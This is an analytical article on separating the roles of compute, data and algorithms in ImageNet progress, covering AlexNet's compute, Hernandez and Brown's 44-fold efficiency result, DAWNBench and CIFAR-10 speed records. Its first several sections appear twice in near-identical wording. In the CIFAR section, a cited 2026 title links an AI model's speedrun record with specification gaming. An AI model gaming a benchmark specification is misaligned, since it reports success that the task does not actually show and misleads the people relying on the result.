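# Compute, Data and Algorithms in Image Classification Progress since 2012

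## ImageNet progress and the idea of accounting for it

Image classification is the task of naming the main object in a photograph. Programs did it badly in 2010 and very well ten years later, and much of the record of that change comes from one test, ImageNet-1k. It has about 1.28 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and 50,000 validation photographs for checking what a program has learned. The best scores rose steeply between 2012 and the early 2020s. Over the same period, researchers used far more computation for training, some trained on far more images, and methods improved. Several studies have tried to work out how much each of these contributed to the rise, much as economists try to work out how much of a country's growth comes from machinery and labour and how much from better ways of using them.

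### The test and its two scores

The full ImageNet collection is much larger than the test. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories, which its makers took from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm that the pictures matched. From this collection the organisers of an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, chose 1,000 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues recount in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The contest began in 2010, and the organisers changed some categories in the first two years and then kept the 2012 list, now called ImageNet-1k. Some of its categories are narrower than everyday ones, including 120 breeds of dog.

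A program's top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which its first guess is the correct label. Its top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. Error is 100% minus accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is used because each photograph has a single label but may show several things, and a program that answers "sofa" to a picture of a dog on a sofa isn't really wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the contest entries ranked in the same order on both scores, so from 2012 the organisers used top-5 error alone. Later research relies more on top-1 accuracy, which leaves more room for improvement.

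The organisers also kept 100,000 test images, whose labels they did not release after the first year. The 50,000 validation images are far easier to use because their labels are public. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used the validation set as their test set in most experiments, and this became the general practice.

### AlexNet and the record since 2012

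The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features, such as summaries of the edges in each patch of an image, and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with a neural network now known as AlexNet. A neural network is a stack of layers of simple arithmetic. Training improves its guesses by slightly adjusting the millions of numbers (parameters) in those layers after each batch of labelled images. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. It was a convolutional network, which means that most of its layers slide the same small filters across the whole image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) reported a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most entries the following year were deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 nearly all were.

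The top-1 accuracy usually quoted for AlexNet, about 63%, comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Two of them were first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of some 15 million images.

| What the Toronto team ran | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 59.3% | 81.8% |
| Five networks, averaged | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Seven networks, averaged, two of them pretrained on all of ImageNet | 63.3% | 84.6% |

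These are validation scores. The four-point gap between the first and last rows matters for any accounting that starts from AlexNet, because the result in the last row required much more computation and more data than the result in the first.

The winner's top-5 error is the simplest timeline for the contest years. Russakovsky and colleagues give the figures up to 2013, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives those from 2014 on. The 2012 figure is for AlexNet trained without outside data.

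| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

According to the textbook, a trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task, so ResNet was the first winner to do better. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

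Since then, records have rested on results that research groups report themselves, usually as top-1 accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives an accuracy of around 87% for the best 2021 networks trained without extra images. Accuracy was higher with extra images. In the paper's comparison of well-known networks, ViT-e's error is 27.6 percentage points below AlexNet's, which works out at an accuracy of about 91%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so any record set by 2026 is at most about nine points higher, and most of the possible improvement over AlexNet came in the decade after it.

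### Counting the inputs

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name three inputs to progress of this kind: compute, data and algorithms. Data is the number of different labelled images in the training set. Algorithms are everything about the method, from the arrangement of the layers to the way in which training adjusts the parameters. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and it is the one input other than data that anybody can count with some confidence. The usual formula is

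training compute = operations per image × 3 × number of images × number of epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

The factor of 3 covers both the forward and backward passes of training. In the forward pass, the network runs an image through its layers to make a prediction. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error. At each layer, the backward pass computes two sets of quantities, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the previous layer's calculations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each set takes about as much computation as the forward step. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the two together take about three times as much. The rule is approximate because, for example,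 the first layer has no previous layer and doesn't need the second set.

For AlexNet the sum goes as follows.

- One image needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds in the forward pass. A multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition, so that is 1.5 billion operations.
- The backward pass brings this to 4.5 billion operations per image.
- An epoch of 1.2 million images takes 5.4 × 10^15 operations.
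- The team trained for about 90 epochs, which makes roughly 4.9 × 10^17 operations.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* uses these factors, though it gives the product as 4.7 × 10^17, and checks the result against an estimate from hardware and training time. AlexNet's team trained the network on two graphics processors (GPUs) for five to six days. Each processor had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, and assuming it ran at a third of that, the total is 5.0 × 10^17. The close agreement may be partly luck, since OpenAI claims accuracy only within a factor of two or three.

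Other published counts for the same network differ by about a factor of two. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from Dive into Deep Learning, rounds the forward pass up to a billion multiply-adds and arrives at 6.5 × 10^17. Hernandez and Brown count a multiply-add as one operation, and their factors multiply to 2.7 × 10^17. The choice of convention doesn't matter if a study applies it to every network. But taking the old network's count from one source and the new network's from another would introduce a factor-of-two error, equal to one doubling of apparent efficiency.

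The count also covers only the final training run of one network. It leaves out the earlier runs in which the team tried other designs and the other six networks behind the 63% score. The two pretrained networks probably took the most computation, since each pass through 15 million images takes about twelve times as much as a pass through 1.2 million. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless pair a score of around 63% with inputs of 4.7 × 10^17 operations and 1.28 million images. AlexNet therefore looks somewhat more efficient in their data than it was, which would make later gains from better methods look slightly smaller. I don't expect the effect to be large, since AlexNet is one of 124 networks.

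## ImageNet progress and the idea of accounting for it

Image classification is the task of naming the main object in a photograph. Computer programs did it badly in 2010 and very well ten years later, and much of the evidence for that change comes from one test, ImageNet-1k. It has about 1.28 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and another 50,000 validation photographs for checking what a program has learned. Between 2012 and the early 2020s the best scores rose steeply. In the same years researchers used far more computation for training, some trained on far more images, and methods improved. Several studies have tried to work out how much each of these causes contributed to the rise, much as economists try to separate the growth a country gets from machinery and labour from the growth it gets by using them better.

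### The test and its two scores

The full ImageNet collection is much larger than the test. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Its makers searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm that each picture matched. The organisers of the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, chose 1,000 of these categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). They changed some categories for 2011 and again for 2012, and the 2012 list is now known as ImageNet-1k. Some of its categories are narrower than everyday ones, including 120 breeds of dog.

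A program's top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which its first guess is the correct label. Its top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. Error is 100% minus accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is used because each photograph has a single label but may show several things, and a program that answers "sofa" to a picture of a dog on a sofa is not really wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both scores ranked the contest entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error to rank them.

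The organisers also set aside 100,000 test images and kept their labels secret. The labels of the 50,000 validation images are public, so those images are far easier to use. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) used the validation set as its test set in most experiments, and most published scores now come from the validation set.

### AlexNet and the record since 2012

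The winners of 2010 and 2011 trained a fairly simple classifier on hand-designed features, such as summaries of the edges in each patch of an image. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called parameters, a little after each batch of labelled images so that the network's guesses improve. The Toronto network, now called AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million parameters. It was convolutional, which means that most of its layers slide small filters across the whole image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) reported a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The following year most entries were deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 nearly all were.

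AlexNet's usually quoted top-1 accuracy of about 63% comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million images.

| What the Toronto team ran | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 59.3% | 81.8% |
| Five networks, averaged | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Seven networks, averaged, two of them pretrained on all of ImageNet | 63.3% | 84.6% |

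These are validation scores. The four-point difference between the first and last rows affects any accounting that starts from AlexNet, because the last result took much more computation and more data than the first.

The winner's top-5 error is the simplest timeline for the contest years. The figures up to 2013 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those from 2014 on come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The 2012 figure is for AlexNet trained without outside data.

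| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task, according to the textbook, so ResNet was the first winner to do better. The organisers retired the classification contest in 2017.

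Since then, the record has been the best result any research group has reported, usually as top-1 accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put the best networks of 2021 at around 87% without extra training images and higher with them. In their comparison of well-known networks, ViT-e's error is 27.6 percentage points lower than AlexNet's, which implies an accuracy of about 91%. Any top-1 record set by 2026 can be at most about nine points higher than that, so most of the possible improvement on AlexNet came in the decade after it.

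### Counting the inputs

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name three inputs to progress of this kind: compute, data and algorithms. Data is the number of different images in the training set. Algorithms are everything about the method, from the arrangement of the layers to the way in which training adjusts the parameters. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and the usual formula for it is

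training compute = operations per image × 3 × number of images × number of epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

The factor of 3 covers both the forward and backward passes of training. The forward pass runs an image through the network's layers to produce a guess. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass computes two sets of quantities at each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one for use in the layer before, and that each takes about as much computation as the forward step. The two passes together therefore take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. The rule is approximate because, for example, the first layer has no layer before it and doesn't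 need the second set.

For AlexNet the sum goes as follows.

- One image needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds in the forward pass. A multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition, so that is 1.5 billion operations.
- The backward pass brings this to 4.5 billion operations per image.
- An epoch of 1.2 million images takes 5.4 × 10^15 operations.
- The team trained for about 90 epochs, which makes roughly 4.9 × 10^17 operations.

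OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* uses these factors, though it gives the product as 4.7 × 10^17, and checks the result with a second estimate based on hardware and training time. The AlexNet team trained on two graphics processors (GPUs) for five to six days. Each GPU could do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second. Assuming each ran at a third of that speed, the total comes to 5.0 × 10^17. The two estimates may be this close partly by luck, since OpenAI claims accuracy only within a factor of two or three.

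Other published counts of the operations used to train AlexNet differ by about a factor of two. The Dive into Deep Learning textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* counts a billion multiply-adds in the forward pass, which gives a total of 6.5 × 10^17 operations. Hernandez and Brown appear to treat a multiply-add as one operation, and their factors multiply to 2.7 × 10^17. The choice of convention doesn't affect comparisons between networks when one study applies it to all of them. But taking the old network's count from one source and the new network's from another could introduce a factor-of-two error, equal to one doubling of apparent efficiency.

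The count also covers only one network's final training run. It leaves out the earlier runs in which the team tried other designs, and the other six networks behind the 63% score. Each pass through 15 million images takes about twelve times as much computation as a pass through 1.2 million, so the two pretrained networks probably used the most. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless pair AlexNet's accuracy of around 63% with the inputs of a single network, 4.7 × 10^17 operations and 1.28 million images. This makes AlexNet look somewhat more efficient than it was, but it is one of 124 networks in their data, so the effect on their results is probably small.

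### The residual

Economists faced a similar problem long before. In growth accounting, a method that goes back to Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, they subtract the growth explained by measured inputs from the growth of a country's output and call what is left the residual. Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, capital (machines and buildings) by 3% and labour by 1.5%. If capital has a weight of one third and labour two thirds, each explains one percentage point of the growth, which leaves a residual of one point. The residual is whatever the measured inputs fail to explain, including errors in measuring them, though people often read it as technical progress.

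The same approach applies to computing. Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 study of algorithmic progress in which Katja Grace estimated how much doubling the hardware improves playing strength in chess and Go, and credited the remaining improvement to software. For ImageNet, the equivalent is to account for compute and images and credit the rest to algorithms. The rest includes some small, specific techniques. AlexNet, for example, averaged its predictions over ten overlapping patches of each image, which added 1.5 points of top-1 accuracy on the 2010 test images. This used no training compute or extra data, so it would have to count as an algorithmic gain.

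Accounting for economic growth is easier than accounting for ImageNet progress in two ways. First, economists can get their weights from income data. If markets are competitive, the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital shows how much capital contributes at the margin, and likewise for labour. Training images earn no income, so a study of ImageNet has to estimate its weights from the scores themselves or from new experiments. Second, national inputs change by only a few per cent a year, so the joint effect of two inputs is negligible. Training compute for image classifiers has grown much faster. By OpenAI's formula, a large ResNet of the 2015 design took about 10^19 operations to train, more than twenty times AlexNet's figure of three years before.

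### Why the split is hard

Those three years also show how the inputs changed together. The contest's training images stayed the same, but the 2015 winner had both a new design and twenty times the compute. Few published networks changed in only one of these ways. Once researchers began to use larger image collections, data changed along with the other inputs, partly because the number of images is a factor in the compute formula. Training on ten times the images for the same number of epochs takes ten times the compute.

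The inputs also depend on one another, as they did in AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues used artificial neurons that pass on positive signals and block negative ones, because networks built from them trained several times faster than those with standard neurons. They write that they could not otherwise have experimented with such large networks, so a better method let them use more compute. They also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, which acted as extra data. Without these copies, the network memorised its training images so badly that they would have had to make it much smaller. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, reduced memorisation further but needed more compute because it roughly doubled the number of steps.

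Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the practical limit is somewhat lower because some labels are wrong. Gains in percentage points therefore shrink as scores rise, however much effort goes into them. The winning top-5 error fell by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012, the year of AlexNet, but by only 1.3 points from 2015 to 2017. Yet each drop removed a little over a third of the remaining error, so the later gain looks minor in percentage points but roughly matches AlexNet's in relative terms.

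The ceiling and the dependence between inputs both make the credit assigned to each input depend on the order in which the inputs are changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 40% error, and that ten times the compute and a new method would each halve the error. Together they reduce it to 10%, a gain of 30 points. If compute changes first, the error falls from 40% to 20%, so compute accounts for 20 points and the method for the remaining 10. If the method changes first, the shares are reversed. Compute therefore accounts for either two thirds or one third of the gain between the same two networks, depending on the order.

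Measuring error proportionally solves the problem in this case, because each factor halves the error regardless of order. Now suppose instead that the new method works only with a lot of compute. With little compute, it has 42% error, slightly worse than the old method. The old method with more compute has 36% error, and the new method with more compute again has 10%.

| Invented case | Changed first | Points credited to compute | Points credited to the method |
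|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor halves the error | Compute | 20 | 10 |
| Each factor halves the error | Method | 10 | 20 |
| The method needs scale | Compute | 4 | 26 |
| The method needs scale | Method | 32 | −2 |

Compute's share is now 13% or 107%, depending on the order. Changing the scale can't fix this, because the method hurts performance if it is added before the extra compute and helps if it is added after. Real methods can behave similarly. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy shrank a Vision Transformer, a design that does very well in large modern networks, until it used no more compute than a convolutional network from 1989, and found that it performed poorly. To get a single set of shares, Erdil and Besiroglu average the credit over every possible order, a technique called Shapley values.

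Researchers have approached the question in several ways. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years. Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, looked for a statistical relation between published error rates and training compute, and Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a model that included compute, data and algorithms. Other groups retrained old networks with modern methods, or collected new test images to see whether the published scores held up. Others have compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort.

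## Retraining networks to match AlexNet

If two networks learn from the same images and reach the same accuracy, the one that needed fewer operations has the better method. Computer scientists compare sorting programs in a similar way, by the work each does to reach the same result. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI applied this idea by fixing the images and the accuracy and measuring how the compute fell as designs improved. This meant they did not have to divide the credit for a rise in accuracy among several inputs. It also avoided comparing gains in percentage points, which shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

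### The experiment

Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, the score their own copy of AlexNet reached in 90 epochs. The original AlexNet, as a single network, had scored 81.8% using ten patches of each image, while Hernandez and Brown used only the central patch.

For "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks", Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of fifteen networks, from AlexNet to designs of 2018. They used nearly the same settings for each, with 256 images in each batch, the same optimiser and a schedule of 90 epochs. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, started at 0.01 for the older designs and 0.1 for the newer ones. They found the first epoch in which each network matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations to that point with the usual formula. They did not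 train the sixteenth network, Google's EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, because its designers sent them the figures.

These are eight of the sixteen results.

| Network | Epochs to reach 79.1% | Operations per image, forward pass (billions) | Total operations (10^15) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 367.7 | 0.7x |
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1x |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 118.6 | 2.2x |
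| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44x |

The paper mislabels its column of totals as "teraflop/s-days". A teraflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 operations. AlexNet's 266 × 10^15 operations are therefore 3.1 teraflop/s-days, and EfficientNet's 6.0 × 10^15 are 0.069. OpenAI gives the correct values on its website, and the ratio of 44 is the same in either unit.

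Most of EfficientNet's advantage over AlexNet comes from learning faster. It needed 4 epochs (passes through the training images) where AlexNet needed 90, a factor of 22, and about half as many operations per image. ShuffleNet v2 reduced epochs by a factor of 4.5 and operations per image by a factor of 5.5. GoogLeNet used more operations per image than AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it still needed fewer operations in total.

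Networks designed for high accuracy saved less compute. ResNet-50 needed only 2.2 times less than AlexNet to match its accuracy. VGG-11 ends up more accurate than AlexNet but used more compute to reach every level of accuracy along the way. Different networks therefore set the efficiency records and the accuracy records, and several of the efficient ones (MobileNet, ShuffleNet) are small.

### Credit for the gain

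Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain to five techniques, but acknowledge that the attribution is rough. They ran only a few tests in which they removed or changed one feature, and otherwise relied on the claims of each network's designers, who they knew had reason to stress what was new.

- Batch normalisation rescales the signals that pass between layers, which keeps training stable. Its inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to reach the accuracy of Inception, the GoogLeNet design, by a factor of 14. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, the network did not learn at all.
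- Residual connections let a layer's input skip past the layer and rejoin its output. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use them, but Hernandez and Brown give no separate figure for their effect.
- Sparsity means connecting each unit to only some of the units in the layer before. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, so Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. That leaves 5.8 of ShuffleNet v2's 25 for batch normalisation and residual connections together.
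- Scaling means choosing a network's depth, width and image resolution to suit the accuracy wanted. Shrinking ResNet-50 in this way made it 2.1 times as efficient at AlexNet's level.
- Architecture search uses a program to try many designs. Hernandez and Brown link it to EfficientNet's 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet v2, though their count leaves out the compute that the search itself used.

Multiplying 14, 4.3, 2.1 and 1.8 gives about 230, five times the gain that the five techniques are supposed to explain. The figures come from different networks and accuracy targets, and some of the techniques probably save the same operations. Hernandez and Brown say that the gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. The list is best read as a guess at which ideas contributed to the measured 44-fold gain.

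### How far the number depends on the setup

The results were most sensitive to the learning-rate schedule. The usual schedule at the time cut the rate tenfold after every 30 epochs, and accuracy jumps at each cut. Many of the newer networks passed AlexNet's score in their 31st epoch, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This barely changed final accuracy but often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. A schedule is part of the method, so it is fair to count the improvement as algorithmic progress. But the result then combines the effects of network design and schedule, and it doesn't show how AlexNet would have done on a smooth schedule.

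The 79.1% target also favours newer networks, because AlexNet reached it only at the very end of its training, when progress was slowest. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and took the other 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. A newer network, which will end up far above 79.1%, passes that score while it is still improving quickly. Hernandez and Brown note that the measured gain would have been 30-fold if the Toronto team had stopped at 62 epochs, but they saw no simple way to correct for this bias.

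Counting in whole epochs also adds some error. EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 epochs, and the gain would have been about 59-fold with 3 epochs or 36-fold with 5. Its designers got to 4 by shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from near zero, from five epochs to one.

Other choices probably led Hernandez and Brown to underestimate the gain. AlexNet's designers were aiming for the accuracy used as the target, but the newer networks' settings were meant for much higher final accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown did little to adapt them. Their copy of AlexNet also started from better initial parameters than the original.

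These errors matter less for the doubling time, which is the number of months divided by the number of doublings. A 44-fold gain is about 5.5 doublings. Hernandez and Brown give the period as 6 years in one table, which would make the doubling time about 13 months rather than the 16 they report. They use 7 years in the rest of the paper, and OpenAI's dates for AlexNet (June 2012) and EfficientNet (May 2019) are 84 months apart. That gives a doubling time of 15.4 months, close to the published figure.

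| Assumption | Gain | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dates | 44x | 84 | 15.4 months |
| "6 years", as in the paper's table | 44x | 72 | 13.2 months |
| AlexNet stopped at 62 epochs | 30x | 84 | 17.1 months |
| Series ends with ShuffleNet v2 | 25x | 73 | 15.7 months |
| Half the measured gain | 22x | 84 | 18.8 months |
| A quarter of the measured gain | 11x | 84 | 24.3 months |

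The ShuffleNet v2 row is reassuring because it doesn't rely on figures supplied by EfficientNet's designers. The last two rows are based on the pessimistic assumption that the whole benefit of the smoother schedule, a factor of two to four, is an artefact. Even then, the doubling time is about two years or less.

### Higher accuracy and the cost of use

The rate might have been specific to AlexNet's accuracy, which was already low by 2015. Hernandez and Brown checked this with a second target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of b0, reached it in 71 epochs. They report a tenfold saving in operations and a doubling time of 17 months, which they found surprisingly close to the 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy.

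The check at ResNet-50's level compares only two networks, and its result depends on the figures used. A tenfold gain over the four years given in the paper implies a doubling time of 14 months. The compute figures on OpenAI's website, 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, give a gain of about 23 times. Over the 53 months between the dates listed beside them, that would imply a doubling time of 12 months. Efficiency probably improved at least as fast at ResNet-50's level as at AlexNet's, but the data don't support a closer comparison.

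The efficiency of inference, the use of a trained network on new images, improved at a similar pace. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations per image after five years, a doubling time of 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer after three and a half years, a doubling time of 13 months. These comparisons don't depend on learning-rate schedules or the number of epochs, so they are useful independent evidence that designs were improving. However, there are very few data points, and the networks were small partly because their designers wanted them to run on phones and other weak hardware.

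### Moore's law and effective compute

Hernandez and Brown compare the 44-fold gain with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 11-fold in seven years. None of the 44-fold gain comes from faster chips, because it is a ratio of operation counts, and a network needs the same number of operations on any chip. Better chips make each operation cheaper, so the two factors multiply. If the cost of an operation had followed Moore's law exactly, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy would have been nearly 500 times (44 × 11) cheaper in 2019 than in 2012.

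Hernandez and Brown apply the same multiplication to the largest AI projects. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying this by the 25-fold efficiency gain of ShuffleNet v2, the record as of 2018, gives a 7.5-million-fold growth in what they call effective compute. They estimate that matching the systems of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more operations, parameters and data and a little tuning but no new ideas, would take 7.5 million times as much compute as the largest runs of 2012 used.

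Hernandez and Brown call this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, with good reason. The factor of 25 comes from small image classifiers trained to a six-year-old level of accuracy, while the factor of 300,000 comes from systems such as AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess. Their product is right only if better methods save the same proportion of compute in very large runs, and on other tasks, as they do in small runs on ImageNet. Nobody can test this directly, because it would mean training a 2012 design at a scale that nobody can afford. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team could have done in 2012 with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because they could not observe the answer.

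They suspect that a factor of 25 is too low. Machine translation became 61 times more efficient in three years, and they argue that methods that first make a capability possible contribute more to progress than later savings do. However, translation is only one more task, and their study covers only tasks on which people already agreed that progress had been fast, so other tasks may have gained less.

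### Operations and dollars

The cost of a training run depends not only on the number of operations but also on other factors, such as the price of chips and how fully the software uses them. Hernandez and Brown illustrate this with DAWNBench, a public contest that a Stanford University group opened in November 2017. Entrants trained a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as quickly or as cheaply as they could. In less than a year, the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, whereas four years of better methods had cut the operations needed for nearly the same accuracy only about tenfold.

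Stanford DAWN's contest results show how much of the 184-fold fall in cost comes from the starting point. The organisers had trained ResNet-152, a large version of ResNet, on four GPUs for 13 days. In September 2018 Google trained the smaller ResNet-50 on one of its own chips in under three hours. Hernandez and Brown date Google's entry to September 2017, a month before the baseline existed. Google's entry was 88 times cheaper than another, less expensive baseline that the organisers posted in October 2017, which cost $1,112.64. By March 2020 Alibaba had brought the cost down to $7.43, only 1.7 times cheaper than Google's entry 18 months earlier. Most of the saving came in the first year, when entrants could cut costs just by wasting less hardware.

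Much waste remained even then. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, found that some of the best entries used special circuits on their GPUs at as little as a tenth of capacity, and that entries spread over many machines could spend more than half their time passing data between them. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) reports that the organisers removed features one at a time from the leading entry for a smaller image set, and found that its speed depended on better software, better hardware and changes to the training method. Of these, only changes to the training method reduce the number of operations.

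A run with Alibaba's software took 21 minutes 38 seconds and cost $7.43 on one machine. On sixteen machines it took 2 minutes 38 seconds and cost $14.42, which is about eight times as fast for nearly double the price.

A method that reaches the target accuracy once may not reach it every time. When Coleman and colleagues reran several entries five times each, one reached 93% in only three runs and another in four. Both used progressive resizing, which trains on small images first and larger ones later. A single successful run can therefore make a method seem to need somewhat less compute than it does on average.

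### Training to a fixed accuracy after 2019

OpenAI planned to keep a public list of efficiency records, but the list on its website ends with EfficientNet in May 2019. According to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, DAWNBench stopped accepting entries on 27 March 2020 because its organisers wanted to focus on MLPerf, an industry benchmark they had helped create. MLPerf also measures the time to reach a set accuracy, but it fixes the network and the training algorithm, so differences in its times mostly reflect chips and software.

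In late 2024, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* still listed ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a target accuracy of 75.90%. The suite dropped the test the following year. NVIDIA lists seven areas for the June 2025 round and reports results for seven models in the next round. None of them is for image classification, and most of the models generate text or images. David Kanter of MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, said in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) that the field's focus on generative AI had come partly at the expense of other uses.

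AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, comes closer to measuring the effect of training methods because every entry runs on the same hardware. *Accelerating neural network training* gives the results of its first round, which had 18 entries from 10 teams. The optimiser Distributed Shampoo won the category that allowed tuning, ahead of popular methods such as Adam. But AlgoPerf combines times from several tasks into one score, so it doesn't show how much compute is needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, or how that amount has changed since 2019.

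The best continuous data series since then is for CIFAR-10, a much easier test with 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, set a training-speed record on the NVIDIA A100, a GPU released in 2020, and converted earlier records to seconds on the same chip. Fulcrum (2026), in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, extends the series to July 2026.

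| Record | Date | A100-seconds to 94% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Page | 2019 | 10.4 |
| tysam-code | 2023 | 6.3 |
| Jordan | April 2024 | 3.29 |
| Jordan, later version | after April 2024 | 2.59 |
| Hiverge | by July 2026 | 1.98 |
| Claude Fable 5, in Fulcrum's test | July 2026 | 1.83 |

The training time needed to reach 94% fell 5.7-fold in about seven years, halving about every 33 months. That is half the pace that Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet. Most of the improvement came after 2023, when the time was halving about every two years. Some of it came from using the chip better. Jordan cut the time by 14% with a tool that rearranges the program for the GPU without changing the arithmetic. The number of operations needed to reach 94% therefore probably fell more slowly than the time.

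The measured gain also depends heavily on the start date. Stanford DAWN's baseline of October 2017 took two and a half hours to train on one GPU, and by 2019 Page needed 26 seconds on a newer one. A CIFAR-10 series that starts in 2017 therefore shows an enormous gain, most of it in the first two years. Jordan notes that the best network of 2011 scored 80.5% with 26 times as many operations as his own needed for 94%. The operations needed for 80.5% must then have fallen more than 26-fold in 13 years, which means they halved in under three years on average.

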